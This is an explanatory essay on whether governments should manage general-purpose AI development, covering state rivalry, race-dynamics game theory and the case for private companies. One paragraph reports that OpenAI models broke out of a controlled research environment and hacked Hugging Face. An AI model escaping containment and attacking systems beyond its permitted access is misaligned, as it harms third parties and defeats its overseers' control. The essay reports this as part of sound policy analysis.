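# Competition between states over general-purpose AI, and whether governments should manage its development

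## The question and the degrees of state involvement

Several governments regard artificial intelligence (AI) as a main source of national power, yet private companies build most of it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from a Stanford University institute, counts 95 notable AI models from 2025, of which companies alone produced 87, or 91.6%. Five came from companies working with universities, one from academia alone and two from other organizations. OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11. The research group Epoch AI picks these models by hand for technical advances, historical significance or citations, so the list is selective, but the imbalance is too large for the selection to explain.

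Governments nonetheless discuss AI in terms of state power. A January 2025 executive order makes it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). In a November 2025 order, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*, President Donald Trump describes the country as being in a race for dominance in AI. China's planners want AI deployed across industry, services, government and science, according to *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an essay in The Cairo Review.

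If a nation's welfare depends this much on AI, should its government take charge of developing it, and to what degree? There are four broad answers. Some people would leave development to private companies. Others would keep it private but under government supervision. A third group would have the government run or own it, and a fourth would use state power to slow or stop the most advanced work everywhere.

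Most countries have no leading AI companies, so the question is different for them. Stanford HAI attributes 50 of the 2025 models to the United States, 30 to China and five to South Korea; no other country had more than one. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) treats the most capable AI as a strategic asset that the host state controls and other states depend on, and considers how willing host governments are to withdraw access. A dependent government has no leading domestic company to supervise or take over, but it can buy access, build its own capacity or join a partnership.

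### Terms

General-purpose AI performs many different tasks, such as writing text, producing images and operating a computer, unlike a system built for one task, such as playing chess. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers make it. They feed a model enormous quantities of text, images or sound, and whenever the model makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections. This first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Further training refines the model for particular uses. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The companies that develop the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are known as frontier labs.

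Model weights and compute matter especially to governments. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, including its connection strengths. Anyone who copies them has the model, and they are hard to guard because they are easy to copy. Compute is the computing power needed to train and run AI. It comes from physical chips, housed in large buildings, that officials can count, tax, ration or withhold.

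Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches skilled humans at most intellectual work. Bengio and colleagues define it more strictly, as AI that matches or outperforms humans on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field.

Since September 2026, "Super Intelligence" has also been the US government's official replacement for the term "Artificial Intelligence", under an executive order announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order applies the new name to everything that American law already calls AI, meaning any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals set by humans (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). That would include a spam filter, so an official claim to lead in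 "Super Intelligence" is a claim about AI of every kind. Existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt, and Trump's science adviser had 60 days to draft a definition for Congress, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. In December, Giella still found both terms on the web pages of the same departments.

The word "superintelligence" also has a contested meaning in proposed law. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their bill, US Congress members Sanders and Casar apply it to AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. Matching humans is the usual threshold for AGI, so their ban would begin well below what most researchers call superintelligence.

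### What national welfare includes

National welfare has at least four parts: security against other states, safety from accidents and misuse, prosperity and its distribution, and political liberty. Governments do not always list all four. The US executive order of January 2025 lists human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security as the purposes of AI dominance, but does not separately mention accidents or liberty.

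These parts can conflict, as they did in early 2026 in a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War. Anthropic had supplied its model, Claude, for classified government work but refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon reportedly objected. The Cairo Review interprets the dispute as being about who draws the line between lawful, safe use and strategic necessity. If the department prevails, the country gains security from a military and intelligence tool that no supplier can switch off, but citizens lose a barrier to surveillance on a scale that human analysts could never manage. A company's refusal is a weak protection for liberty, since nobody elected the company and its managers may change their minds.

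### Six degrees of involvement

States can be involved in AI development to different degrees. At the lowest, a government promotes AI and buys it. With more involvement, it requires developers to disclose information and run tests, then requires them to get permission before training or releasing a system, and then directs private work and owns shares in companies. At the highest, the government runs development entirely itself.

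A government that only promotes and buys AI leaves decisions about development with the companies. Buying still gives it some influence, because a company that earns much of its revenue from the state will find it hard to refuse the state's conditions. A government can also run its own projects alongside the companies' projects. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes one, the Genesis Mission, in which the Department of Energy is to build an AI platform for scientific research from federal supercomputers and data.

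Disclosure rules require companies to report what they are training and how it performs in safety tests. Officials learn what a model can do, but the rules give them no power to block its release. Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in 2023, required such reports for large models. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes it as the only binding federal regulation aimed specifically at frontier AI. The order is no longer in force, and the arrangement that replaced it in June 2026 is voluntary.

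A licence gives them that power, but its effect depends on when companies need one. If they need it before training a model, a refusal prevents the model from being made. If they need it only before release, the weights are already on the company's computers, where its staff can use them and a spy can copy them. Officials can also ban development by everyone. Sanders and Casar would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced development until a new federal body has rules and review procedures in place, with prison terms of up to 20 years for violators. Enforcing such a ban requires much the same tools as licensing, including inspectors, technical thresholds and penalties.

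Direction means officials decide part of what companies work on, and for whom. According to the Cairo Review, in the United States this would involve classified development, priority access to chips and power, secure facilities for selected models and government instructions on how to use computing capacity. The companies would come to resemble defence contractors.

With public shareholding, the state becomes a part-owner and receives part of the profits, which appeals to people who worry mainly about how AI's gains are distributed. In June 2026, Trump expressed interest in public stakes in the leading labs, and his administration had already taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel.

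People who call for a "Manhattan Project for AI", named after the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, usually mean full government operation. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes several routes to a national project, a single development effort under government direction. The government could nationalise existing developers, start an independent project or form a partnership with private firms. In each case, it would probably also have to prevent unauthorised development elsewhere by absorbing friendly projects and blocking hostile ones.

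### Ownership and control

The six degrees are not a simple scale of control, because a government that owns a tenth of a company may have less say over its models than one that owns nothing but issues licences. It helps to divide control, as the Cairo Review does, into decisions about who has custody of the system, who authorises its release, who may use it, and who makes the final decision in a dispute. Different parties can hold these powers.

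China is the main example of control without ownership. Its leading labs are largely private, but officials can influence them through party channels, security reviews, data rules, model registration, government purchasing and the allocation of compute. The Cairo Review argues that Beijing therefore has little need to seize the labs, and that a blunt takeover could drive away the researchers who make them valuable.

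A government could also achieve the same result by controlling compute. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* considers a government that monopolises the computing power needed for the largest training runs. Companies would remain in private hands but could no longer train a leading model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a gentler version, in which chipmakers would sell their most advanced chips first, and perhaps eventually only, to a US-led partnership of companies and allied governments. Private training would remain legal, but developers would join the partnership, and the number of leading projects would fall from perhaps four to perhaps one. Such plans are more feasible than they would be in most industries because a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, as Stanford HAI notes. This concentration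 also places much of the leverage outside American territory.

A state can also have ownership without control. If it holds a minority stake and has no seat on the board, it collects dividends but decides very little. Even a wholly public institution can have private managers. Sandia National Laboratories works on nuclear weapons for the US Department of Energy, but a subsidiary of Honeywell manages and operates it under contract. The acknowledgements of *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a paper by one of the subsidiary's employees, describe this arrangement. The government keeps the final say through the contract and leaves daily management to the firm.

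Growing state control over labs that stay privately owned is called soft nationalisation. The Cairo Review judges that this is already under way in the United States and that formal nationalisation remains an option for a crisis.

### The argument for state management

The case for putting a government in charge rests on five claims:

1. *AI will largely determine national welfare.* If AI turned out to be one useful product among many, ordinary commercial law would be enough.
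2. *Other states are competing for it.* A country that develops AI badly, or late, may then find itself at the mercy of one that did not.
3. *Companies left alone will not deliver what the nation needs.* They may spend too little on protecting their weights or on preventing accidents, for example, because much of the resulting harm would fall on other people.
4. *The state would do better.* A fault in private development is no proof that officials can correct it.
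5. *The costs of state control do not cancel the gain.* Such costs might include slower research, the loss of skilled staff, alarm in foreign capitals and a dangerous concentration of power at home.

The argument depends on all of these claims except, arguably, the one about foreign competition. A government with no rivals could still want control to prevent accidents or share the profits. Rivalry mainly adds urgency and increases the disadvantage of any measure that slows the work.

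The more state involvement someone proposes, the more they have to show. To justify compulsory testing, they need to show only that companies would otherwise test too little and that officials can interpret the results competently. To justify having the government run the labs, they need to show that companies would fail the nation even under supervision and that public managers could build leading models themselves. Evidence that companies are careless is often used to argue for a takeover, but it supports only inspection.

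The four positions accept different parts of the argument, roughly as follows.

| Claim | Private development | Government supervision | Government operation or ownership | State-enforced restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will largely determine national welfare | Often accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted, mainly because of the possible harm |
| Other states are competing for it | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted, as part of the danger |
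| Companies left alone will not deliver what the nation needs | Rejected | Accepted for safety and security | Accepted | Accepted |
| The state would do better | Rejected | Accepted for setting and enforcing rules | Accepted for development or ownership | Accepted for stopping dangerous work |
| The costs do not cancel the gain | Rejected | Accepted for limited powers | Accepted | Accepted for the power to prohibit |

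Supporters of private development reject the argument's claim about companies. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a White House executive order, attributes the American lead in AI to the industry's talent and to the government's refusal to burden it with regulation. On this view, companies already deliver what the nation needs. Some supporters also dispute the more dramatic claims about AI's importance. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has rejected comparisons between AI chips and atomic bombs, pointing to the chips' use in video games and medical imaging.

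Advocates of supervision think that private firms should build AI but should not be the only judges of their own work. Their position overlaps with that of people who prefer private bodies to state regulators. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) supports encouraging firms to give the government models to test for national-security risks before release. It also observes that so few firms work at the frontier that the law can follow what they do without a massive expansion of the state, which bears on the cost of supervision.

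Those who favour a national project accept all five claims, and some add an argument about the survival of government itself. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests that centralised development may be crucial for the state to keep its monopoly on violence, because advanced AI could give so much power to whoever holds it. This reason for state control would apply even if the companies were careful and efficient.

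Advocates of restraint agree that companies cannot be trusted with the decision, but they do not want the government to build the same technology. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, says the bill targets machines that humans cannot control. Public ownership would not make such machines any safer. Because a ban in one country would leave developers in other countries free to continue, the bill would commit the United States to seeking international agreements and using measures such as export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world.

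## How competition between states affects private AI research

Companies decide how much to spend on AI research, and how careful to be, by weighing their own gains and losses. But much of the research's effect on national security falls on people who are neither their customers nor their shareholders. Economists call such effects externalities. Most arguments for making AI research a government concern rely on these externalities and on the claim that any company that tries to correct them alone will be at a disadvantage against its competitors.

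### What companies leave out of account

Some side effects of private AI research are beneficial. For example, when a lab uses its model to fix a security flaw in free software, every hospital and power station that runs the software becomes harder to attack, but few of them pay the lab. The lab will therefore do less of this work than the country would be willing to pay for.

A company may spend too little on protecting its model weights from theft, because much of the harm would fall on the rest of its country. The company loses some business to whoever copies its model, while the country may lose a military lead. Suppose that better protection costs $2 billion and would prevent a theft that costs the company $1 billion and the rest of the country $10 billion. The country as a whole would benefit from the protection, but the company would lose money by paying for it. *Against racing to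 AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) put AI companies' security in 2025 at level two or three on a five-level scale, where level five means withstanding a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state.

Shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, so an AI accident that kills millions of people costs them no more than one that only bankrupts the company.

A government could correct much of this with security standards, subsidies or liability rules, without owning anything. Rivalry between companies is harder to correct. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out that a company that pauses could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world any safer. Investors add to the pressure. The same paper cites an estimate that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of which run for years.

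*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing labs that divide their compute between customers, safety research and capabilities research. Labs that finish earlier have better odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab ruins all three. In the model, racing labs pass through the most dangerous stretch of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a rule that sets one pace for all three, the labs would do best to take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6%.

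Danger can be measured in points, each roughly equal to a 1% chance of catastrophe when the total risk is small. Labs acting together would accept another month's delay if it reduced the danger by 0.25 points, while a lab acting alone would require a reduction of 8.3 points. Of those 8.3 points, 0.25 come from impatience, 0.5 from disregard for the other labs' losses, and about 7.5 from fear of losing the prize.

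If one lab alone slows to the common pace, its rivals cut their research only from 50% to 35% of their compute. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, about a quarter of the improvement a binding rule would bring. The starting figures of 18 months and 75% are assumptions taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. When Gan starts from 25% instead, the common rule still reduces the risk to about 4%. Six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The accord calls for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so in this model it would not slow the race.

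### The same problem between states

A government can impose one pace on every AI lab in its territory. But like a lab competing with other labs, a government competing with other governments bears only part of the harm that its own AI might do, and it cannot make its rivals slow down. *Who Can Say No?* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the perceived need to keep a lead over China limits how far democracies can slow their own companies.

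A leading state has some room to slow its labs before a rival catches up. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a follower six months behind gets 81% of its initial progress by absorbing the leader's discoveries. If the leader halts, the follower has less left to absorb as it closes the gap, so it needs 12 months to catch up. But domestic rules can backfire. In the same paper, if the follower keeps racing, a monthly ceiling on risk makes the leader's own labs safer but raises the total danger to the world, because it slows the leader late in development, when systems are very capable and the follower can catch up.

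Two states both gain if they pause AI development, but each could benefit by secretly resuming it. Gan finds that an agreement can last as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either side gains from cooperating. Compute keeps growing during a pause, so a state that cheats needs less and less time to break out. In one illustrative case, the agreement remains worthwhile for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start.

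Some proposals would put a country's labs under one management. This would end the rivalry among those labs but not their rivalry with foreign developers, which might intensify if other governments believed the project was a weapons programme.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

A common defence of racing is that if one state does not build powerful AI, a rival will. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, identifies this as the logic of the prisoner's dilemma. The table below shows the payoffs that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use to represent the case for racing, with state A's payoff first in each cell.

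| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

A gets more by racing whether B holds back (4 instead of 3) or also races (2 instead of 0). B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back. Mutual racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices where neither side can gain by changing only its own choice.

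In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that superintelligence fits a different game, the stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but each can catch a hare alone.

| Stag hunt | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here A prefers to hold back if B holds back, and to race if B races. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria, and which one occurs depends on whether each side trusts the other to hold back. With these payoffs, A does better by holding back if it thinks the chance that B will do the same is greater than one in nine. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, that chance would have to be greater than one in two.

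States could share a strong interest in restraint and still race. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the US government sees a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. A government that fears Chinese dominance as much as destruction would go ahead. If inspections lowered the chance of China building it to below 10%, the same government would hold back.

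The crucial difference between the tables is whether racing alone is better than mutual restraint. That depends on how much power the winner would gain, how likely the race is to end in disaster, and how much worse a disaster would be than losing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum revise the first table by lowering the payoff from mutual racing from 2 to 1, because of the dangers, and the payoff from racing alone from 4 to 3, because even the winner might not dominate. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but in their table it is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. The game becomes a stag hunt only if racing alone is also dangerous enough to be worth less than 3.

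Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, make it possible to calculate where one game turns into the other. Each of two states can race, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pause to make its system safe, which costs it speed. A safe win is worth 1. If the winner takes everything, a safe loss is worth 0. For two equally capable states that are fairly sure the technology is possible, their formulas give these results:

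- If a catastrophe costs less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win, both race, as in the prisoner's dilemma.
- If it costs between 1.6 and 8.9 times as much, each does what it expects the other to do, as in the stag hunt.
- If it costs more than that, each pauses regardless of the other.

Neither table applies when one state is far ahead. With a lead of 0.3 on the model's scale, the leader pauses whatever its rival does. The follower has less to lose by gambling, so it keeps racing unless the harm from a catastrophe reaches about 3.9 times the value of winning.

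These thresholds assume that a pause removes all risk, which favors pausing. The cost that governments perceive also matters for policy. Roussel and colleagues argue that this cost is rising, but part of their evidence is President Biden's order on AI safety, which is no longer in force.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model with a bleaker result. A catastrophe would hit both sides whoever caused it, so it cancels out when each side compares its options, leaving only the fear of coming second. This reasoning holds only if a state's own restraint would not make a catastrophe less likely, for example because its rival is certain to build the same dangerous system. Otherwise, the risk of catastrophe is still a reason for restraint. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that adding cumulative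 catastrophic risks to the game could create conditions for cooperation.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that much of this work builds on. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

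A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team does not mind who wins if its enmity is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if its enmity is 1.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. How safe can the leader be without losing its lead?

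1. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ.
2. By doing so, the follower wins with an AI that works safely with a probability of just under *s* − Δ. That is also its expected payoff.
3. By staying behind, the follower gets 1 − *e* if the leader's AI works, so its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*).
4. Cutting safety to win therefore pays if *s* − Δ is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

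The leader wants to be as safe as possible without tempting the follower to overtake it. Its safety level is therefore Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is greater than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. The formula assumes that the follower never cuts its safety so far that it would regret winning. A reckless follower could push the leader's safety level even lower.

With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, so there is a 75% chance of disaster. To win, the follower would have to cut its own safety below 0.15, for an expected payoff of just under 0.15. Staying behind gives it 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15. If the leader were any safer, the follower would overtake.

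If the leader's government sets up a national project that doubles the lead to 0.2, and enmity stays the same, safety rises to 0.5. If the rival sees the project as a threat and enmity also doubles, to 0.8, safety remains at 0.25. If enmity doubles but the lead does not grow, safety falls to 0.125. In this model, a national project makes the race safer only if it increases the lead by a larger proportion than the enmity.

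A project might also help without speeding up research, because only the gap between the top two teams matters in the model. Suppose two American labs have capabilities of 1.00 and 0.95 and a foreign lab has 0.90. The leader is 0.05 ahead of its closest rival, the other American lab. Merging the two would raise the lead to 0.10, even if the merged project were no more capable than the better lab. This probably overstates the benefit, since every pair of teams in the model has the same enmity. Two companies in one country may mind each other's success less than two hostile governments would.

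### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when each team's capability is a random value between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. A high *µ* means that skill matters more than cutting corners, and it always lowers the risk. The table shows the probability of disaster their formulas give for some sample values.

| What teams know about capabilities | Two teams, *µ* = 2, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *µ* = 2, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *µ* = 0.5, *e* = 0.5 |
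|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, even about their own | 0% | 60% | 50% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams usually increases the danger, and always does when teams know either nothing or everything about capabilities. When each team knows only its own capabilities, adding teams can lower the risk, because only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors. For example, with *µ* at 4 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

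More surprisingly, the race is always safest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals', since a team that learns of a close rival has reason to cut corners. But when enmity and *µ* are both low, as in the last column, it is safer for teams to know everyone's capabilities than only their own.

Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge and building trust between nations to reduce enmity. A national project would merge teams within one country but might damage trust between countries. Their result on information is a weaker guide to policy, because teams in the model choose only once and cannot respond to what they later observe.

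In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can continuously adjust how fast they develop AI. Danger arises when the leading system gets ahead of safety research. If the danger is low, firms that start level cannot sustain restraint. If it is in a middle range, racing and restraint are both stable, as in the stag hunt. If it is high, racing at full speed regardless of the rival is no longer an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their results might also apply to the United States and China.

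The boundaries depend on *α*, the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability; *β*, the rate at which that profit falls as its rival's capability grows; and *g*, the speed of safety research as a share of the maximum speed of development. The middle range covers rates of danger from (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) to (1 − *g*)*α*, which is 0.5 to 1 when *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5. Faster safety research lowers both boundaries, so it makes restraint easier to sustain.

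Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain here, whereas it reduced the danger in the older model. If firms can hide new systems until release, one that breaks an agreement to hold back can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. If the delay is long enough, restraint fails under some of the conditions where it could otherwise work. Information about rivals increases the danger when firms can use it only to decide how many corners to cut, but it helps when they can use it to enforce a bargain.

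Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) model technology races between states in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They find that states compete less when they discover they are far apart in capability, but that information can also raise the risk.

### Changing the model's assumptions

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score wins everything, however small its lead. Later models make small leads less decisive. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), teams share the market's benefits in proportion to their speed. In Gan's model of three labs, a lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one in three if all are level. Making an early finish half as decisive reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that races are usually more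 dangerous when small leads count for more. The case for urgent state action therefore depends heavily on whether the first state to succeed could keep its advantage.

In the original model, the prize is also fixed, and losing to a hated rival can be at most as bad as disaster. Roussel and colleagues drop the second restriction by letting disaster be worse than defeat, which makes a stag hunt possible. In their model, a smaller prize also makes a mutual pause easier to sustain. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, equally capable states can sustain a pause once the loss from a catastrophe is about 0.8 times the value of winning, down from 1.6. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, accounts for the returns that states earn before the race ends.

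States may even be able to divide the gains from AI by agreement. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the leader shares other technical discoveries and the follower gives up one dangerous technology in return. Such a pact can sometimes hold without an outside enforcer. Followers may also be more patient than the 2013 model implies. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a follower that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

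*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes another assumption, that a disaster affects every team equally. *To regulate or not* (2019) assumes the opposite, that the risk falls only on the developer that ignores safety. Which assumption is more accurate depends on the accident. A faulty product mostly hurts its maker and its customers, so the maker already has a reason to fix it. A system that escapes human control could harm everyone, so the argument for a common rule is much stronger in that case.

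Finally, in the original model, safer development is always slower. That is too pessimistic for some kinds of work, because customers may prefer a safer product. In the model of *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), firms invest more in safety when they compete on it. But competition also lowers their profits, leaving them less money to invest. And customers can reward only the safety they can judge, and everyday reliability is easier to judge than protection against a rare catastrophe or a foreign spy.

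Requiring more safety work does not remove the incentive to race either. In Gan's model, when every lab has to raise the share of its compute used for safety research from 5% to 25%, the labs take compute away from customers and raise the share used for capabilities research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe still falls from 75% to 54%, but it would fall to about 4% if the labs also had a common limit on speed.

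## The case for leaving development to private companies

Supporters of private development want companies to decide what to build, while the state promotes the industry, buys its products and removes obstacles. They argue that rivalry between developers helps discovery, and that whoever imposes a common rule may do it badly. Models of the AI race omit both possibilities and treat rivalry mainly as a source of danger.

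The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) made this approach US policy. It calls for "private-sector-led innovation" and describes AI as too important to "smother in bureaucracy" at such an early stage. David Sacks, one of its three signatories, is an investor who advised President Trump on AI until March 2026 and now chairs the president's council of science advisers. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made a broader argument in a June 2026 essay against nationalisation. Jensen Huang of Nvidia disputes the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons often used to support calls for state control.

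### Many companies or one plan

Thierer describes markets as a process of discovery. Nobody knows in advance which technical approach will work, so a country learns by letting many firms try different ones. Some of today's leading AI firms were unknown to the public a few years ago, and a planner choosing a national champion then would probably have missed them.

Suppose five labs each try a different approach to a problem, and each approach has a 20% chance of working. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, compared with 20% for a single project that picks one approach. But if all five labs copy the same approach, the chance is again 20%, and the country has paid for the work five times.

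The leading labs use broadly similar methods, so the gain from variety is smaller than the difference between 67% and 20%. A national project could also fund several teams, but one management would still decide which teams to close, whereas researchers with a rejected idea can now take it to another company or investor. Having several firms also protects the country if one collapses. Sacks argued in a November 2025 post, reported by WMBD Radio, that the United States has at least five major frontier companies and that others would replace any that failed.

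It is less certain that there will still be five companies in a few years. Jeremy Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that Amodei thinks AI naturally concentrates economic power because powerful models need so much compute. Fortune (2025) reported that Sacks expects many specialised startups to build on general models. He also expects open models, whose weights anyone can download, to limit monopoly. Amodei objects that open models need compute too. The Action Plan would make compute easier to get by encouraging a market where startups and academics can buy it without the long contracts that large cloud companies often require.

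### What prices reveal and what they miss

Companies learn from prices and profits what people find useful. Kahn reports that in August 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year, more than seven times its pace at the end of 2025, partly because of demand for its coding tools. Customers' spending showed that programming deserved priority, without any official having to decide this, and gave rival labs a reason to improve their own tools.

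Investors also learn from losses, but only if they bear those losses themselves. Those who expect a government rescue will fund projects that customers do not want. Sacks ruled out a federal bailout for AI in his November 2025 post.

Prices do not reflect the harm that AI does to people who neither buy nor sell it. Sacks's answer is product liability, the rule that a manufacturer pays for harm caused by a defective product. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports his view that liability and market pressure already discipline AI companies, so they need no approval process. From 9 December 2026, the European Union will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so injured people will not need to prove negligence. But the EU also regulates AI directly, so it is not an example of liability replacing regulation.

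Liability works well for ordinary accidents. If a defect has a 10% chance of causing $100 million of harm, a company that must pay for the harm gains from any fix that costs less than $10 million. But a company worth $1 trillion could pay only a tenth of $10 trillion in damage, so its incentive to prevent that damage would be only a tenth of what it should be. It is also hard to see who could sue if a foreign state stole a model and gained a military advantage from it.

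The Action Plan does not consistently favour liability either. It calls for a review of the Federal Trade Commission's earlier investigations, in case any would make companies liable in ways that hold back AI. The commission mainly enforces consumer protection and competition law, which are separate from product liability, but a government that relies on the courts to discipline companies has little reason to narrow the grounds for suing them.

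Sacks also doubts the danger is large enough to justify intervention. In Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, he finds "very little evidence" of an imminent catastrophe and says the government should act if evidence of a real problem appears. He concedes that Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability, is "at the level of a cyber weapon".

An accident in July 2026 offers some support to both sides. OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. According to Kahn, OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks and tightened its controls, partly because of the attack and partly because of the risks of an unreleased model. OpenAI corrected itself, but only after another company had been harmed. Companies can learn from accidents of this size, but they may not get the chance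 after a much larger one.

In September, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI that if they feared superintelligence, they could agree not to build it. Constantin reports that he rejected their request for an antitrust exemption, saying it would let them "form a cartel". But competitors who agree to hold back a product risk antitrust suits, and in Gan's model a lab that slows down alone achieves much less than a rule that binds every lab.

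### What officials know and want

If the government owned part of the industry, officials would have to decide which firms to support, which technical solutions to develop and which uses to allow. Thierer expects political influence to settle these questions. Officials lack much of what companies learn from their customers and failed experiments, and they have their own goals. Thierer points out that the Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. A partly state-owned AI company might face similar pressure to keep an unneeded data centre open.

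Supporters of public ownership could call the steel case a success, since the state protected jobs that shareholders would have cut. Thierer would rather pursue such aims through broad taxes and rules that apply to every firm, so that managers have less reason to seek favors from politicians.

Officials also know things that companies do not, such as what foreign spies are trying to steal and which technical details would help someone build a weapon. The Action Plan relies on this knowledge when it asks a centre in the Department of Commerce to work with developers to test frontier models for cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Checking a finished model for specific dangers requires much less knowledge than choosing a research programme, so the argument that officials know too little is stronger against a national project than against testing. Governments have also sometimes directed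 technology well. The Action Plan itself cites the space race, which a government agency ran, as an American victory.

### How temporary controls could last

Sacks calls a regulatory agency "a DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicts long waits for approval and a handicap against China. Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026) also reports his fear that voluntary arrangements would become compulsory. In his scenario, the AI industry first creates a body to regulate itself, modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. Its standards and pre-release tests start out voluntary but later become law. Regulators then apply them to open models, which nobody can centrally monitor or withdraw after release. Open models cannot meet the requirements, so they disappear.

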